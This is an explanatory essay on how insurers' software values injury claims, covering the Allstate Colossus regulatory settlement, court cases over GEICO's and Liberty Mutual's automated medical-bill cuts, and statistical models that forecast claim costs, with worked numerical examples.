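Regulators had fined Allstate for refusing to hand over records, and Florida threatened in 2008 to stop it from selling new car insurance unless it released its McKinsey documents. Allstate then posted 150,000 records online. Steven Nachman, a deputy superintendent at New York's insurance department, told CLM, an association for claims professionals, that regulators acted because of a "cottage industry" of lawsuits and accusations about Colossus. Robert Hartwig, president of the industry's Insurance Information Institute, blamed "a small group of consumer advocates".

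The examination began on March 30, 2009, with Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York in the lead. It was the first time that several states had jointly examined a national insurer of cars and homes over its claims software. The Idaho Department of Insurance order, which has the full agreement with Allstate attached, describes three phases:

- a review of Allstate's injury claims practices since the mid-1990s, including its redesign of claims handling and its adoption of Colossus
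- an analysis of its claims data
- a review of individual claim files, if the lead regulators thought it necessary

The regulators hired a contractor, INS Regulatory Insurance Services, to do much of the work. It reviewed more than a million pages, including manuals, training materials, complaint data and documents from the Hensley case. It also interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees at offices in four states and watched CSC demonstrate the program. Allstate supplied data on nearly two million injury claims. The contractor spent over 8,500 hours on the work, which would have allowed about 30 seconds a page if it had spent every hour reading.

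After the second phase, the regulators decided they did not need to look at individual files, so the third phase never took place. They could see what Allstate had paid and what Colossus had recommended, but not whether the adjuster's entries matched the doctor's notes, so they could not detect when an adjuster had entered a herniated disc as a soft-tissue injury.

The data also included no claims from before Allstate introduced Colossus, in 1995 and 1996, to compare with later payments. They covered claims on which adjusters had used Colossus, for accidents from 1995 to mid-2009, and all injury claims that Allstate paid and closed in 2008. The 2008 claims did allow a comparison between claims valued with and without Colossus, although the two groups probably differed in the kinds of injury involved. The published findings do not mention such a comparison.

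### What the regulators found

The lead regulators wrote that they "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims", a statement Allstate quoted in its defense. That is narrower than a finding that Allstate paid fairly, and the regulators added that they had reached no conclusion about any particular claim.

Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car injury claims and settled over 90% of those within the "Evaluation Range". The evaluation consultant set this range, which could differ from the one Colossus produced, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how closely Allstate's valuations followed the program. The regulators found no evidence of a rule that required staff to settle within a range of the Colossus value.

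The regulators criticized how Allstate managed tuning. The agreement describes the problem mildly, as a need for "enhanced management oversight", and says the examination found nothing improper in any particular tuning or choice of claims. New York's officials were blunter in public. Claims Journal reported their finding that Allstate had not tuned the program uniformly across its regions. According to Hemenway, who interviewed Nachman for *National Underwriter*, the program did not always account for regional differences or reflect recent settlements. Nachman also told CLM that regional managers had too much discretion and that some left out important data such as jury verdicts.

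Leaving out verdicts matters because they are the main evidence of what an injury is worth when the insurer does not set the price. If the managers dropped high verdicts, the program's recommendations would have been lower. The published documents don't show how many regions did this or how much it changed the values.

### The remedies

Allstate signed the agreement on August 27, 2010. By October, 45 states had joined, and Romano and Hunter later counted 47. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing and had 180 days, until April 4, 2011, to make the changes.

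Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus. The agreement includes four model letters, which vary by whether the claimant has a lawyer and whether the claim is against another driver or under the claimant's own uninsured or underinsured motorist cover. All four explain, in nearly the same words, that the program uses information about the injury, treatment and prognosis to recommend a value, and that the adjuster treats this value as one factor among many. Allstate was to send the letter near the start of a claim, when it asked for medical records, so the letter could only say that adjusters "may" use Colossus. It gave no injury codes, range or dollar values, and Allstate did not have to send a second letter once it had valued the claim. A careful reader might still have been prompted to ask what the adjuster had entered.

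Allstate also promised not to require staff to settle solely on the basis of Colossus's valuation, and not to give adjusters or evaluation consultants incentives to settle above or below it. It would put its main claims practices into one manual and explain in writing any decision to skip a Colossus update. Its internal auditors, whose reports went to Allstate executives, would check whether staff had entered data accurately and tuned the program according to the rules.

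Of the $10 million that Allstate paid, the four lead states received $50,000 each toward their expenses. The rest was for training examiners to review claims software, and the participating states divided it in proportion to Allstate's sales of car liability insurance in each state. A state that could not reserve its share for training would put it in its insurance department's general fund, according to Hemenway. New York's share was $1.2 million. The $10 million came to about $5 for each claim in the data, and none of it went to claimants.

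The lead regulators could check Allstate's compliance once a year. If they found a material failure, they would notify Allstate, which had 30 days to correct it. Any state could still take action. The agreement expired on December 31, 2015.

### Why claimants could not enforce it

The agreement was between Allstate and the regulators, and one clause provided that it gave no rights to anyone else. A claimant who never received the letter, or whose adjuster had an improper incentive, therefore could not sue Allstate for breaking the agreement.

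Under another clause of the agreement, nobody was to offer it as proof or an admission of wrongdoing. The regulators also agreed to keep the examination documents as confidential as Illinois law allowed, and to warn Allstate of any request for them in time for Allstate to oppose it. A lawyer for an injured person would therefore have struggled to use the million pages the examiners had collected.

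The states gave up the right to punish Allstate for the matters covered by the findings, but they could still investigate individual complaints. Regulators generally do not decide what an injury is worth, however. Policyholders could also bring a bad faith suit, which the Consumer Federation of America (2014) described as expensive and slow.

### The new tuning procedure

The agreement specified how Allstate would adjust its dollar values. Every 12 to 18 months, head office would collect the claims that had closed since the last tuning and on which adjusters had used Colossus. The aim was a payment rate (total paid divided by total recommended) as close to 1.00 as possible, with no more than half of the claims settled above the recommendation.

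Head office would first remove any claim in which:

- Allstate paid nothing
- the payment was no higher than the special damages
- the claimant was partly at fault, or another party contributed to the payment
- disfigurement came to $5,000 or more, or to at least half of the recommended general damages
- the payment reached or exceeded the policy limit

It would then remove results where the ratio of payment to recommendation was at least three standard deviations from the median, and flag every remaining claim paid at least 50% above or below the recommendation. A specialist would review each flagged claim and could remove it only if something Colossus does not consider had strongly influenced the payment. Head office would recheck at least a tenth of these removals.

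For each region, Allstate would draw a sample large enough for 95% confidence and send the data to CSC. A payment rate below 0.98 or above 1.02 would normally lead to a change in the values. CSC would recommend the change, and Allstate would decide whether to make it. If a region had two tunings in a row without a change, head office would order a review of how staff there valued claims.

The new requirements improved on a system that had left much to regional managers. They gave Allstate a fixed schedule and a numerical trigger, and made it harder to remove claims selectively. Romano and Hunter, however, wrote that none of the requirements had a substantive effect on the tuning.

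### How a low starting level can pass the test

Settlements tend to follow the recommendations, so dollar values that started out too low can pass this test. This is an inference from the procedure, not a finding from the examination of Allstate.

Suppose an insurer used to settle a certain kind of neck injury for $10,000. It installs Colossus with its values set 20% lower, so the recommended range is $6,400 to $8,000. The table shows what the test would do in three invented situations.

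| What happens after installation | Average payment | Payment rate | Result of the next tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim settles in the middle of the range | $7,200 | 0.90 | Values fall by 10% |
| 70% settle at $7,600 and 30% at $8,900 | $7,990 | 1.00 | No change |
| Claimants push the average well above the range | $8,800 | 1.10 | Values rise by 10% |

In the middle row, the average payment is 20% lower than before the software, but the insurer passes both parts of the test because its payment rate is almost exactly 1.00 and only 30% of claims settled above the recommendation. The 30% is plausible, since Farmers reported settling about that share of its Colossus claims above the range.

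The first row is worse for claimants. The test uses the top of the range as the target, so adjusters who always settle inside the range produce a rate below 0.98, and the procedure then lowers the values further. The next range would run from $5,760 to $7,200.

In the third row the procedure works in claimants' favor, because higher settlements raise the recommendations. This may well have happened at the companies where, according to ISO, adjusters learned to get higher numbers out of Colossus. Whether a low starting level lasts depends on how often adjusters and claimants settle above the recommendation.

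The Consumer Federation of America argued in a 2014 letter to the insurance commissioners that tuning is cumulative and that a better process does not remove the effect of past mistakes. It said the only complete fix would be to reinstall the program and repeat the benchmark sessions. The 2010 agreement required benchmark sessions only for permanent impairment. Even those might not have solved the problem, because by then many experienced adjusters had worked with Colossus for 15 years.

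The letter also warned that regions left untuned for years would rely on old settlements, and that the software did not adjust for inflation. The review after two unchanged tunings partly addressed this, but it did not correct for inflation automatically.

The exclusions can move the result in either direction. Take ten claims, each with a recommendation of $8,000. Allstate pays $8,000 on eight of them and nothing on the ninth, and a jury awards $24,000 on the tenth.

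| Claims counted | Total paid | Total recommended | Payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | $88,000 | $80,000 | 1.10 |
| Without the unpaid claim | $88,000 | $72,000 | 1.22 |
| Without the jury award | $64,000 | $72,000 | 0.89 |
| Without either | $64,000 | $64,000 | 1.00 |

Removing unpaid claims raises the rate and so tends to raise future recommendations, while removing high awards tends to lower them. The rule on policy limits can also help claimants, because a $60,000 injury that settles for a $30,000 limit would otherwise pull the rate down. The rule on extreme results probably works against them, because a payment can be several times the recommendation but cannot fall below zero. The procedure did not mention jury verdicts, so large ones would have been candidates for removal as outliers. Romano and Hunter argued that verdicts should stay in because they are the best measure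 of what a claim is worth.

### The Consumer Federation's objections

The strongest evidence behind the federation's criticism was Romano's experience of tuning Colossus at Allstate, but the examiners never contacted him. They spoke to dozens of other Allstate employees, and Romano had previously been in a dispute with the company, but he could have told them how staff chose the claims for tuning. The agreement barred incentives for adjusters and evaluation consultants but did not mention their managers, many of whom could earn bonuses. Romano said that his own pay at Allstate's head office had depended partly on severity results, meaning the average cost of claims.

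The federation also objected that the examination had not covered data entry. Internal audits might catch some errors, but Allstate conducted those audits itself. Romano and Hunter wanted regulators to compare the codes in claim files with the medical records and find out whether anyone had told adjusters to change their entries. They also wanted insurers to keep every version of each Colossus report, so that an examiner could see if a value fell between versions.

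Their most useful proposal for claimants was to give them that report. It would show the injuries and prognosis the adjuster had entered, any reduction in the medical bills, the lost wages, the share of fault and the recommended range. The Utah driver who was told only the final offer of $9,100 could have seen that the adjuster had cut $2,000 from the bills and put 30% of the blame on the driver. The report would not have shown whether the dollar value per point was too low, because judging that takes data on many claims. Until regulators required disclosure, the federation advised claimants to ask for the program's high and low figures and refuse anything below the high one.

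Romano and Hunter suggested a way to judge the level itself that would have avoided the circularity. Allstate had bought the online insurer Esurance in 2011. If it introduced Colossus there, regulators could take claims that Esurance had already valued without the program and see what Colossus would have recommended.

The regulators did not think the software itself was the problem. "As a concept, there is nothing wrong with using this software," Nachman told Hemenway. "You just have to do it right." The regulators thought such programs could make claims handling more objective and efficient, and that examiners needed training to monitor them. New York had already begun preliminary examinations of other car insurers, and Nachman told CLM that the state wanted to use the Allstate agreement as a template.

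The Consumer Federation of America took its objections to the NAIC's national meeting in December 2012. By May 2014 it saw no sign that the NAIC had taken further steps to correct the examination. It asked for a new one, with experts who had used Colossus, and for states to regulate vendors such as CSC directly. It also went further than *Low Ball* had, saying it expected a proper examination to lead the NAIC to consider a model law ending the use of such programs. It argued that people experience pain differently, so the value of one person's suffering should not depend on what others received. That objection would also apply to an adjuster who looks up past settlements by hand.

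## Automatic cuts to medical bills in no-fault claims, 2011 to 2024

Bill-review software may already have reduced the medical bills that an adjuster enters into Colossus. This software matters most in no-fault cover, or personal injury protection (PIP), where the insurer owes reasonable expenses for necessary treatment. The software turns "reasonable" into a maximum price and "necessary" into a maximum number of weeks of treatment.

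The cut on a single bill is usually small, so policyholders and medical providers have fought these programs mainly through class actions. In a successful Oregon case, Mark Strawn sued Farmers because it would not pay the part of a medical bill above the 80th percentile of other providers' charges (Insurance Journal, *Lawsuit Against Farmers Given Class Action Status in Oregon*, 2000). The claims were for breach of contract and fraud (Oregon Supreme Court, *Strawn v. Farmers Ins. Co. of Oregon*). The jury awarded the class $900,000 in compensation and $8 million in punitive damages (Willamette University, 2013). The Oregon Court of Appeals would have limited the punitive damages to four times the compensation and interest, but in 2011 the Oregon Supreme Court upheld the judgment of nearly $9 million (Bricketto, *Ore. High Court Won't Free Farmers From $9M Judgment*, 2011). The US Supreme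 Court declined to hear Farmers' appeal in January 2012.

Yvonne Green had PIP cover with GEICO when she was injured in a car crash in Delaware in September 2011. GEICO used the same percentile rule as Farmers and a second rule that denied payment for certain treatments given more than eight weeks after the accident. Green's challenge to both rules failed in 2022.

### A maximum price and a maximum number of weeks

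Once GEICO has confirmed that the accident caused the injury, its software applies what the company calls the Geographic Reduction Rule. Providers bill every procedure under a standard code, and GEICO's database holds the charges billed under each code, with the date, the first three digits of the provider's ZIP code and the type of provider (doctor, chiropractor or physical therapist). The program finds the 80th percentile of comparable charges. GEICO pays bills up to that amount in full and pays only that amount on higher ones.

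Suppose ten physical therapists in one area each set a price for the same session. The 80th percentile is the eighth-lowest price, which is $130 in this example.

| Therapist | Charge | GEICO pays | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $90 | none |
| 2 | $95 | $95 | none |
| 3 | $100 | $100 | none |
| 4 | $105 | $105 | none |
| 5 | $110 | $110 | none |
| 6 | $115 | $115 | none |
| 7 | $120 | $120 | none |
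| 8 | $130 | $130 | none |
| 9 | $160 | $130 | $30 |
| 10 | $210 | $130 | $80 |

GEICO pays $1,125 of the $1,235 billed, and the 9% cut falls entirely on two providers. If those two had also charged $130, GEICO would have cut nothing, so the rule does not always reduce 20% of bills.

The cap can also move when no provider changes prices. If the eighth therapist retired and a new one charged $100, the eighth charge on the list would be $120. GEICO updated the database every six months. Green's lawyers produced a chart of caps that they said swung wildly, and GEICO replied that the chart covered too few bills and only unusual ones.

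The second rule, the Passive Modality Rule, covers treatments that a patient receives without effort, such as heat packs, ultrasound and electrical stimulation. GEICO considers these unnecessary once an injury is about eight weeks old. The program uses only the accident date, the treatment date and the procedure code to identify these later treatments, and it recommends paying nothing for them. A patient with a sprained neck could have a heat pack covered in week seven and refused in week nine. GEICO had admitted that passive treatment was still appropriate after eight weeks if the patient combined it with active exercise, according to the Delaware Superior Court's *Green v. GEICO General Insurance Company* (2021).

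The evidence for both cutoffs was weak. GEICO adopted the price cap in the 1990s on a software vendor's recommendation and never studied whether the 80th percentile, which it called the industry standard, was a fair measure. It cited medical literature for the eight-week rule, but Green's lawyers said the same sources included warnings against applying such a limit automatically.

### The notice and the request for re-evaluation

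Delaware gives a PIP insurer 30 days to pay a claim or explain in writing why it won't. GEICO sends the patient and the provider an explanation of review, which lists the treatment, the amount billed, the amount paid and the reason for any cut. It also tells them how to ask for a re-evaluation.

If the price cap caused the cut, the notice shows code 765. GEICO asks for medical records to check that the provider used the right procedure code. If the code is right, GEICO compares its payment with what similar providers nearby charge. That repeats much of the comparison behind the original cut, so the request is most likely to help a provider who used the wrong code.

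Code 767, which covers passive treatment, gives the provider more guidance. GEICO asks for records it can use to judge how long the acute phase lasted, given the patient's age, diagnosis and treatment. The records must include objective findings and show progress toward active exercise. GEICO may then seek an independent medical review. The software used none of this information when it recommended refusing the bill, so a therapist's notes could change the result. Neither code mentions the 80th percentile or the eight-week limit, so a patient could not tell from the wording exactly which test the bill had failed.

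No public figures show how often GEICO paid more after a re-evaluation. One of Green's own providers disputed several payments in October 2012, but the public version of GEICO's brief blacks out what happened next. A GEICO training document said that an attorney or policyholder "cannot dispute reductions", though GEICO argued that other exhibits contradicted it.

If the cut is not reversed, the provider may bill the patient for the rest, which is called balance billing. Delaware's insurance department tells insurers to pay the undisputed part and try in good faith to settle the rest with the provider. Green's lawyers still submitted dozens of examples of GEICO policyholders whom providers had billed for the difference and sent to collection agencies. The trial judge thought this had happened to Green too, but GEICO denied it.

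Suing over one bill rarely makes financial sense. Delaware adds interest to late personal injury protection (PIP) payments at 1.5% a month from day 31, 2% from day 61 and 2.5% after day 120. On an $80 cut to a therapist's bill, the interest is about $4.40 after 120 days. The insurer pays the claimant's lawyer only if the claimant proves bad faith.

### The 2021 ruling on human involvement

Green first sued in 2014. The case reached the Superior Court in 2017, and the judge let it proceed as a class action in 2019. Rehabilitation Associates, a treatment center, represented the medical providers. The plaintiffs alleged that GEICO breached its contract and acted in bad faith by cutting bills without any human involvement. They also asked the court for a declaratory judgment, a formal ruling that the two rules violated Delaware's PIP statute.

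Asked whether the processing was done "without a person looking at it", a GEICO witness answered, "Exactly." GEICO said the rules only made recommendations and licensed adjusters had the authority to depart from them. Judge Davis accepted that adjusters had some role but found no evidence of an employee rejecting a recommendation. He also worried that people tend to assume automated systems are accurate. The witness and GEICO could both be right if adjusters reviewed a bill only after someone complained.

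Davis came close to ruling for the plaintiffs on the contract claim. An insurer that doesn't respond to a PIP claim within 30 days loses its defenses. *Appellees' Answering Brief on Appeal and Cross-Appellants' Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (Cross, Simon and Vild, 2021) quotes an exchange in which GEICO's lawyer agreed with this. If running the two rules did not count as processing a claim, GEICO had made no valid objection in time and owed the bills in full. Davis found this reasoning persuasive but felt bound by a 2020 Delaware Supreme Court decision. In that case, State Farm had paid half price for a second spinal injection, and the court required the medical provider to prove first that its charges were reasonable.

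He also rejected the bad-faith claim, because the law on such software was too unsettled for him to call GEICO's conduct unjustifiable. But he granted the declaratory judgment. Delaware courts judge a medical charge by factors that include the difficulty of the treatment, the time it took and the provider's training and reputation. GEICO's cap ignored most of them, so a highly respected surgeon had the same limit as a less skilled one. Davis did not object to automation itself, but wrote that until the rules took account of the relevant factors, "human judgment should not be eliminated from the process."

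### Why the plaintiffs lost on appeal

In April 2022, about a year after the declaratory judgment, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed it in *GEICO General Insurance Company v. Green* (2022) and upheld the rulings for GEICO on contract and bad faith.

The contract claim failed because the policy required GEICO to pay reasonable and necessary expenses but did not specify how to identify them. To show a breach, the plaintiffs needed to prove that GEICO had left such expenses unpaid, but they had expressly declined to prove that their bills were reasonable and necessary.

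The plaintiffs' second contract argument relied on a Delaware regulation under which a policyholder must agree in writing to any sublimit or percentage reduction in PIP cover. The court gave an example with two providers. One charges $300 where the 80th percentile is $330, and GEICO pays the bill in full. The other charges $280 where the 80th percentile is $250, and GEICO pays $250. Because the rule left many bills untouched, the court decided it was not a sublimit. This is a narrow reading, since an ordinary sublimit also has no effect on a bill below it. The court said, however, that GEICO should disclose the rules.

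Under Delaware law, GEICO could not have acted in bad faith without breaching the contract. The court added that GEICO had a reasonable justification anyway, because it compared local charges, relied on medical studies, and had adjusters review the records when someone asked for a re-evaluation, a procedure that helped it defend even the cuts nobody had challenged.

GEICO had also argued that only the Insurance Commissioner could decide whether the rules were lawful. The court disagreed, holding that judges can declare such rules unlawful. But it reversed the declaratory judgment because the plaintiffs had challenged the rules in the abstract. The statute requires payment of reasonable and necessary expenses, so claimants must first prove that their own expenses qualify. If the expenses qualify, the insurer must pay them in full, regardless of what its software recommended.

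The judges did not rule that the 80th percentile was a sound measure of a reasonable price. They also left open whether an insurer must investigate a claim to "process" it, the question Davis had relied on.

### Schiff v. Liberty Mutual

Stan Schiff, a neurologist near Seattle, sent 20 bills to Liberty Mutual over several years. Liberty cut two of them to the 80th percentile of charges, one from $380 to $339 and the other from $945 to $841.73. Schiff sued on behalf of Washington's providers, but an earlier settlement in Oregon barred the class claims and left a dispute over $144.27.

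In 2022, in *Schiff v. Liberty Mutual Fire Insurance Co.*, the Washington Court of Appeals considered whether Liberty's method was unfair under the state's consumer protection law. State rules prohibit insurers from refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation. Liberty agreed that it had relied solely on the percentile and had not investigated Schiff's background or any other justification for his rates. The court ruled for Schiff on that basis. The same court had ruled in 2018, in a case against American Family, that insurers must assess each bill individually.

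In *Schiff v. Liberty Mut. Fire Ins. Co* (2024), the Washington Supreme Court reversed this in February. The majority found that the statutes did not require an insurer to look into a provider's qualifications. It considered a comparison of local charges relevant to whether a price was reasonable, and held that Liberty's practice was not unfair. It also corrected the lower court, which had described the method as paying 80% of the average charge. In the example of the ten therapists, that method would limit payment to $98.80 and cut eight bills instead of two.

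Other parts of the majority's reasoning are weaker. It said that the database, FAIR Health, already reflected doctors' experience because it included everyone's bills. But if experienced doctors charge more, their bills are the most likely to exceed the cap. The majority also cited *Green* as support, although the Delaware plaintiffs lost because they had not proved that their own bills were reasonable.

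Justice Stephens, dissenting, accepted insurers using the database as a tool but objected to Liberty relying on it alone, because a charge above the 80th percentile may still be reasonable. Liberty's subsidiary Safeco used the 85th percentile, so it could find a charge reasonable that Liberty found excessive. Stephens saw nothing in the majority's reasoning to stop an insurer from dropping to the 70th.

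She also argued that percentile rules affect prices, and cited a study of Alaska, where health insurers had to pay out-of-network providers at least the 80th percentile. The study attributed an 8.61% to 24.65% increase in health spending to the rule. Alaska repealed it in January 2024, and a judge upheld the repeal, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Court sides with state on repeal of 80th percentile rule for health insurance* (2025). But Alaska's rule set a minimum payment and Liberty's set a maximum, so the study is weak evidence of whether a cap lowers charges.

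### Proving a case against a rule

Under Delaware law, a claimant who wants to recover the amount cut from a bill must show that the treatment was necessary and the price reasonable. Evidence could include the provider's notes, testimony about the difficulty of the treatment, and what comparable providers charge. The claimant does not have to discredit the software. Someone who wants to stop the insurer from using a rule to cut bills must first prove the same things.

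This makes a class action difficult. Thousands of patients can share a complaint about one rule, but whether each patient needed a heat pack in week nine is a separate question. In *Appellant GEICO General Insurance Company's Opening Brief* (Bradley, Fox and colleagues, 2021), GEICO's lawyers presumed that Green's side had declined to prove its bills reasonable for this reason. Individual questions would have defeated the class, as they had in an earlier federal case against the same two rules. Declining to prove the bills reasonable kept the class together but lost Green's side the appeal.

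Claimants can get around this when a law or contract regulates how the insurer reaches its decision. Oregon's statute presumes that a PIP expense is reasonable unless the insurer denies it within 60 days, and GEICO's lawyers argued that this made Oregon different from Delaware. The Oregon court also excused members of Strawn's class from proving that each had relied on the alleged fraud, according to Farmers' petition to the US Supreme Court, summarized in SCOTUSblog's *Farmers Insurance Company of Oregon v. Strawn*. Delaware also prohibits insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation, but only the Insurance Commissioner can enforce that ban. In a 2009 federal case over similar auditing software, the plaintiffs lost because they could not identify any policy term that prohibited it.

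Since *Schiff*, the closest decision in the other direction has come from health insurance, not no-fault cover. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a federal court in California let at least part of a proposed class action proceed over an algorithm that allegedly denied claims in bulk. The members say their insurer skipped the individual review that its criteria required.

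## Predicting the cost of an injury from past claims, 2010s to 2026

GEICO based its price cap on past charges, but people chose the 80th percentile and wrote the rule that applied it. By the 2010s insurers were also using models whose rules a computer derives from records of closed claims. These models forecast what a new injury claim will cost, sometimes within days of the accident. The insurer can use the forecast to decide who handles the claim, how much money to set aside for it and, at some companies, what to offer.

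Insurers want to predict the cost of an injury early because a few claims account for most of the total. PropertyCasualty360's *Divining Bodily Injury Claims* (2010) attributed more than 70% of the total cost to the worst 10% of cases. The insurer Zurich built models to estimate how likely a claimant was to have surgery or sue, according to Claims Journal's *Zurich Models Help Identify, Manage Bodily Injury Claims Better* (2014). Adjusters had usually learned of a surgery or lawsuit only after it happened, when it was too late to limit the cost.

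### From closed claims to a forecast

An insurer builds a model from a training set, a large collection of closed claims whose final cost it knows. The model learns to predict that cost, called the target, from inputs, which can be anything the insurer recorded while handling the claim. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), a paper on forecasting the final cost of single claims, separates facts that are fixed when someone reports the accident, such as the type of claim, from facts that change later, such as whether the claim is still open. A forecast made in the first week has to rely mostly on the fixed facts.

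*Methods and systems for injury segment determination*, a State Farm patent (Westhues, Dionesotes and colleagues, 2022), lists information an insurer might use: photographs, data recorded by the vehicle, notes typed by call-center staff and adjusters, and where and how doctors treated the injury. Existing conditions such as diabetes or heart disease can also be included, and the patent mentions taking them from medical records that patients have agreed to share. A patent describes a design, so it doesn't prove that State Farm uses all of this information.

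The simplest model is a regression formula. Here is an invented one with three inputs:

ln(expected cost) = 9.4 + 0.6 × ambulance + 1.1 × fracture + 0.03 × speed change

"Ambulance" and "fracture" are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the speed change is how many miles per hour the car gained or lost in the collision. Because the formula predicts the natural logarithm (ln) of the cost, each input multiplies the predicted cost instead of adding a fixed sum. An ambulance ride multiplies it by about 1.8 and a fracture by about 3.

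| Claim | ln(expected cost) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The Utah driver: 10 mph, no ambulance, no fracture | 9.7 | $16,300 |
| The same at 20 mph | 10.0 | $22,000 |
| The same at 10 mph, with an ambulance | 10.3 | $29,700 |
| 20 mph, ambulance and fracture | 11.7 | $120,600 |

A statistical program chooses the four numbers in the formula so that the forecasts for the training claims are as close as possible to what those claims cost. Analysts then test the formula on closed claims left out of the training set. Statisticians call this kind of formula a generalized linear model.

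Boosted trees replace the formula. A decision tree sorts claims with yes-or-no questions (was there a fracture? is the claimant over 60?) and gives each resulting group one number. A boosted model builds many trees in sequence and adds up their numbers. In the basic version, each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones, as *Joint Distributional Copula Regression for Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity via Boosting* (2026) explains.

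Suppose the average training claim cost $15,000, so the model begins by forecasting $15,000 for every claim. Claims with a fracture cost $35,000 on average, $20,000 more than the forecast. The first tree separates these claims from the rest, and the model adds a fraction of the gap, say 10%, raising their forecast to $17,000. The second tree adds 10% of the remaining $18,000, raising it to $18,800. Training stops when more trees no longer improve the forecasts for claims outside the training set.

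Trees can capture combinations that the formula misses. The formula multiplies the cost by 1.8 for every ambulance ride, whereas a boosted model might raise the cost a lot for a 75-year-old's ride and barely at all for a 20-year-old's, without an analyst specifying that combination. But the boosted model is hard for a person to read. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023), which compared models for setting premiums, tried boosted models with 100 to 5,000 trees.

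The gain in accuracy may not justify using a model nobody can explain. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) compared regression, boosted trees and other models on the size of car insurance claims. It found only minor differences, and no model was best throughout. The comparison was not limited to injuries, and richer injury data might favor boosted trees. Still, an insurer that says it needs such a model should have to show how much accuracy it adds.

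### Thresholds and queues

A forecast affects a claimant once the insurer attaches thresholds to it. For example, an insurer might send claims below $15,000 to a fast track, claims above $100,000 to a specialist, and the rest to ordinary adjusters. The Utah driver, whose forecast is $16,300, would get an ordinary adjuster. If the insurer had estimated the speed change at 7 mph instead of 10, the forecast would be $14,900 and the claim would go to the fast track, even though the injury would be the same.

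The State Farm patent describes tiers of this kind, with one for people treated without a hospital stay, one for those who stayed a day or less, one for those who stayed up to a week, and one for dismemberment, paralysis and death. DataRobot, a company that sells modeling software, suggests assigning complex claims to experienced adjusters and to nurse case managers, who follow a patient's treatment.

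The fast track can benefit people with minor injuries by paying them sooner, but it is riskier for those whose apparently minor injuries turn out to be serious. CCC offers insurers a portal where claimants upload documents and receive a settlement offer. Alling (2024), in *How Early Insights and Integrated Solutions Drive Better Outcomes for Third-Party Casualty*, says that the portal reduces contact with adjusters on simple injury claims and speeds up settlement. With fewer conversations, adjusters have fewer chances to learn of new symptoms, such as numbness in an arm, before the claimant signs a release.

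Insurers typically score the risk of fraud separately. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* that, in surveys by state regulators, between about half and two-thirds of insurers were using or considering AI to refer claims for further investigation, depending on the type of insurance. Some insurers also use low fraud scores to fast-track claims.

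### How far one claim can be from the forecast

Injury payments vary widely in two public datasets. *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem* (Hong, 2025) used 22,036 settled claims from accidents that happened between 1989 and 1999 in an unknown location. *A new strategy for finite-sample valid prediction of future insurance claims* (Hong, 2026) used 1,340 car injury claims from a 2002 study by the Insurance Research Council, an American industry body.

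Both papers calculate a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next claim with a chosen probability. Hong's method, conformal prediction, compares the next claim with past ones without assuming that costs follow a particular formula. Each interval starts at zero, so only its upper end matters.

| | 22,036 claims, 1989–1999 | 1,340 claims, 2002 study |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $13,845 | $2,331 |
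| Average | $38,367 | $5,954 |
| Middle half of claims | $6,279 to $35,123 | $640 to $3,995 |
| Largest | $4,485,797 | $1,067,697 |
| Upper end of 90% interval | $85,333 | $8,330 |
| Upper end of 95% interval | $148,993 | $16,330 |

From the larger dataset, an insurer could predict with 90% confidence only that the next claim will cost less than $85,333, which is six times the median. For 99.5% confidence, the level required by European rules on insurers' capital, the limit rises to $544,093. In both datasets, a few very large payments raise the average above what three-quarters of claimants received. A model that forecasts the average would therefore produce very different numbers from one that forecasts the median, even from the same claims.

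These intervals overstate the uncertainty of a good model, because they make little use of what is known about each person. In the larger dataset, Hong's calculation adds up the numerical codes for a claimant's injuries, legal representation and dates, then divides the sum by 22,036, so these details can move the upper end by only a few cents. The $85,333 is in effect the 90th percentile of all the settlements, whether the injury is a bruise or a broken spine. A model that gave the injury proper weight could set a much lower limit for the bruise.

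The smaller dataset does not describe the injury. Hong used the claimant's sex, age and marital status, whether they wore a seat belt and whether their driver had insurance. These facts did not narrow the 90% interval, whose upper end was $8,330 with them and $8,090 without them. Hong cautions that one sample cannot settle which approach is better. A commercial model with full medical files should do better than either calculation, but no public figures show by how much.

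The guarantee applies only to the overall rate of correct predictions, so even a reliable interval can be wrong for a particular kind of claim. If 900 of 1,000 claimants have sprains that cost less than $85,333 and 100 have serious injuries that cost more, the interval is wrong for every seriously injured person even though it is right 90% of the time.

Ordinary models can also produce ranges that are far too narrow. Hong simulated claims with occasional very large costs and fitted a regression model whose assumptions did not fit them. Its 99.5% intervals contained the next claim only 57.8% of the time, while those from random forests, which average many decision trees, did so 98.8% of the time. The regression intervals were reliable when the assumptions were correct, but an insurer can't be certain of its assumptions with real claims. An adjuster who sees "$16,300" with no range beside it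 has little reason to think that a demand for $30,000 might be fair.

### What insurers paid and what they owed

The main problem for claimants is that these models are trained to predict what insurers paid, and greater accuracy would not solve it. A settlement depends on the injury, but also on how long the claimant could wait for money, how well they negotiated and whether they had a lawyer. A policy limit can also keep a settlement below the value of the injury, and unless the insurer corrects for this, the training data contains only the lower figure.

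*Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods* (2026) estimated how various features of US liability cases affected the median settlement. Injuries and deaths were key factors, but the median also rose sharply with the number of lawyers and expert witnesses on the plaintiff's side, and more moderately with the number on the defense side. Lawyers may not have caused the increase, since they may choose stronger cases and hire more experts when more money is at stake, but a model trained on settlements will learn the pattern either way.

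Suppose an insurer has closed 100 claims for the same neck sprain, with the same treatment and the other driver clearly at fault. Forty claimants had lawyers and settled for $20,000 each. The other 60 had no lawyer and settled for $12,000 each. The table shows the forecasts of three hypothetical models for the next person with this injury.

| Model | Forecast without a lawyer | Forecast with a lawyer |
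|---|---|---|
| Uses legal representation as an input | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Leaves it out and forecasts the average | $15,200 | $15,200 |
| Leaves it out and forecasts the median | $12,000 | $12,000 |

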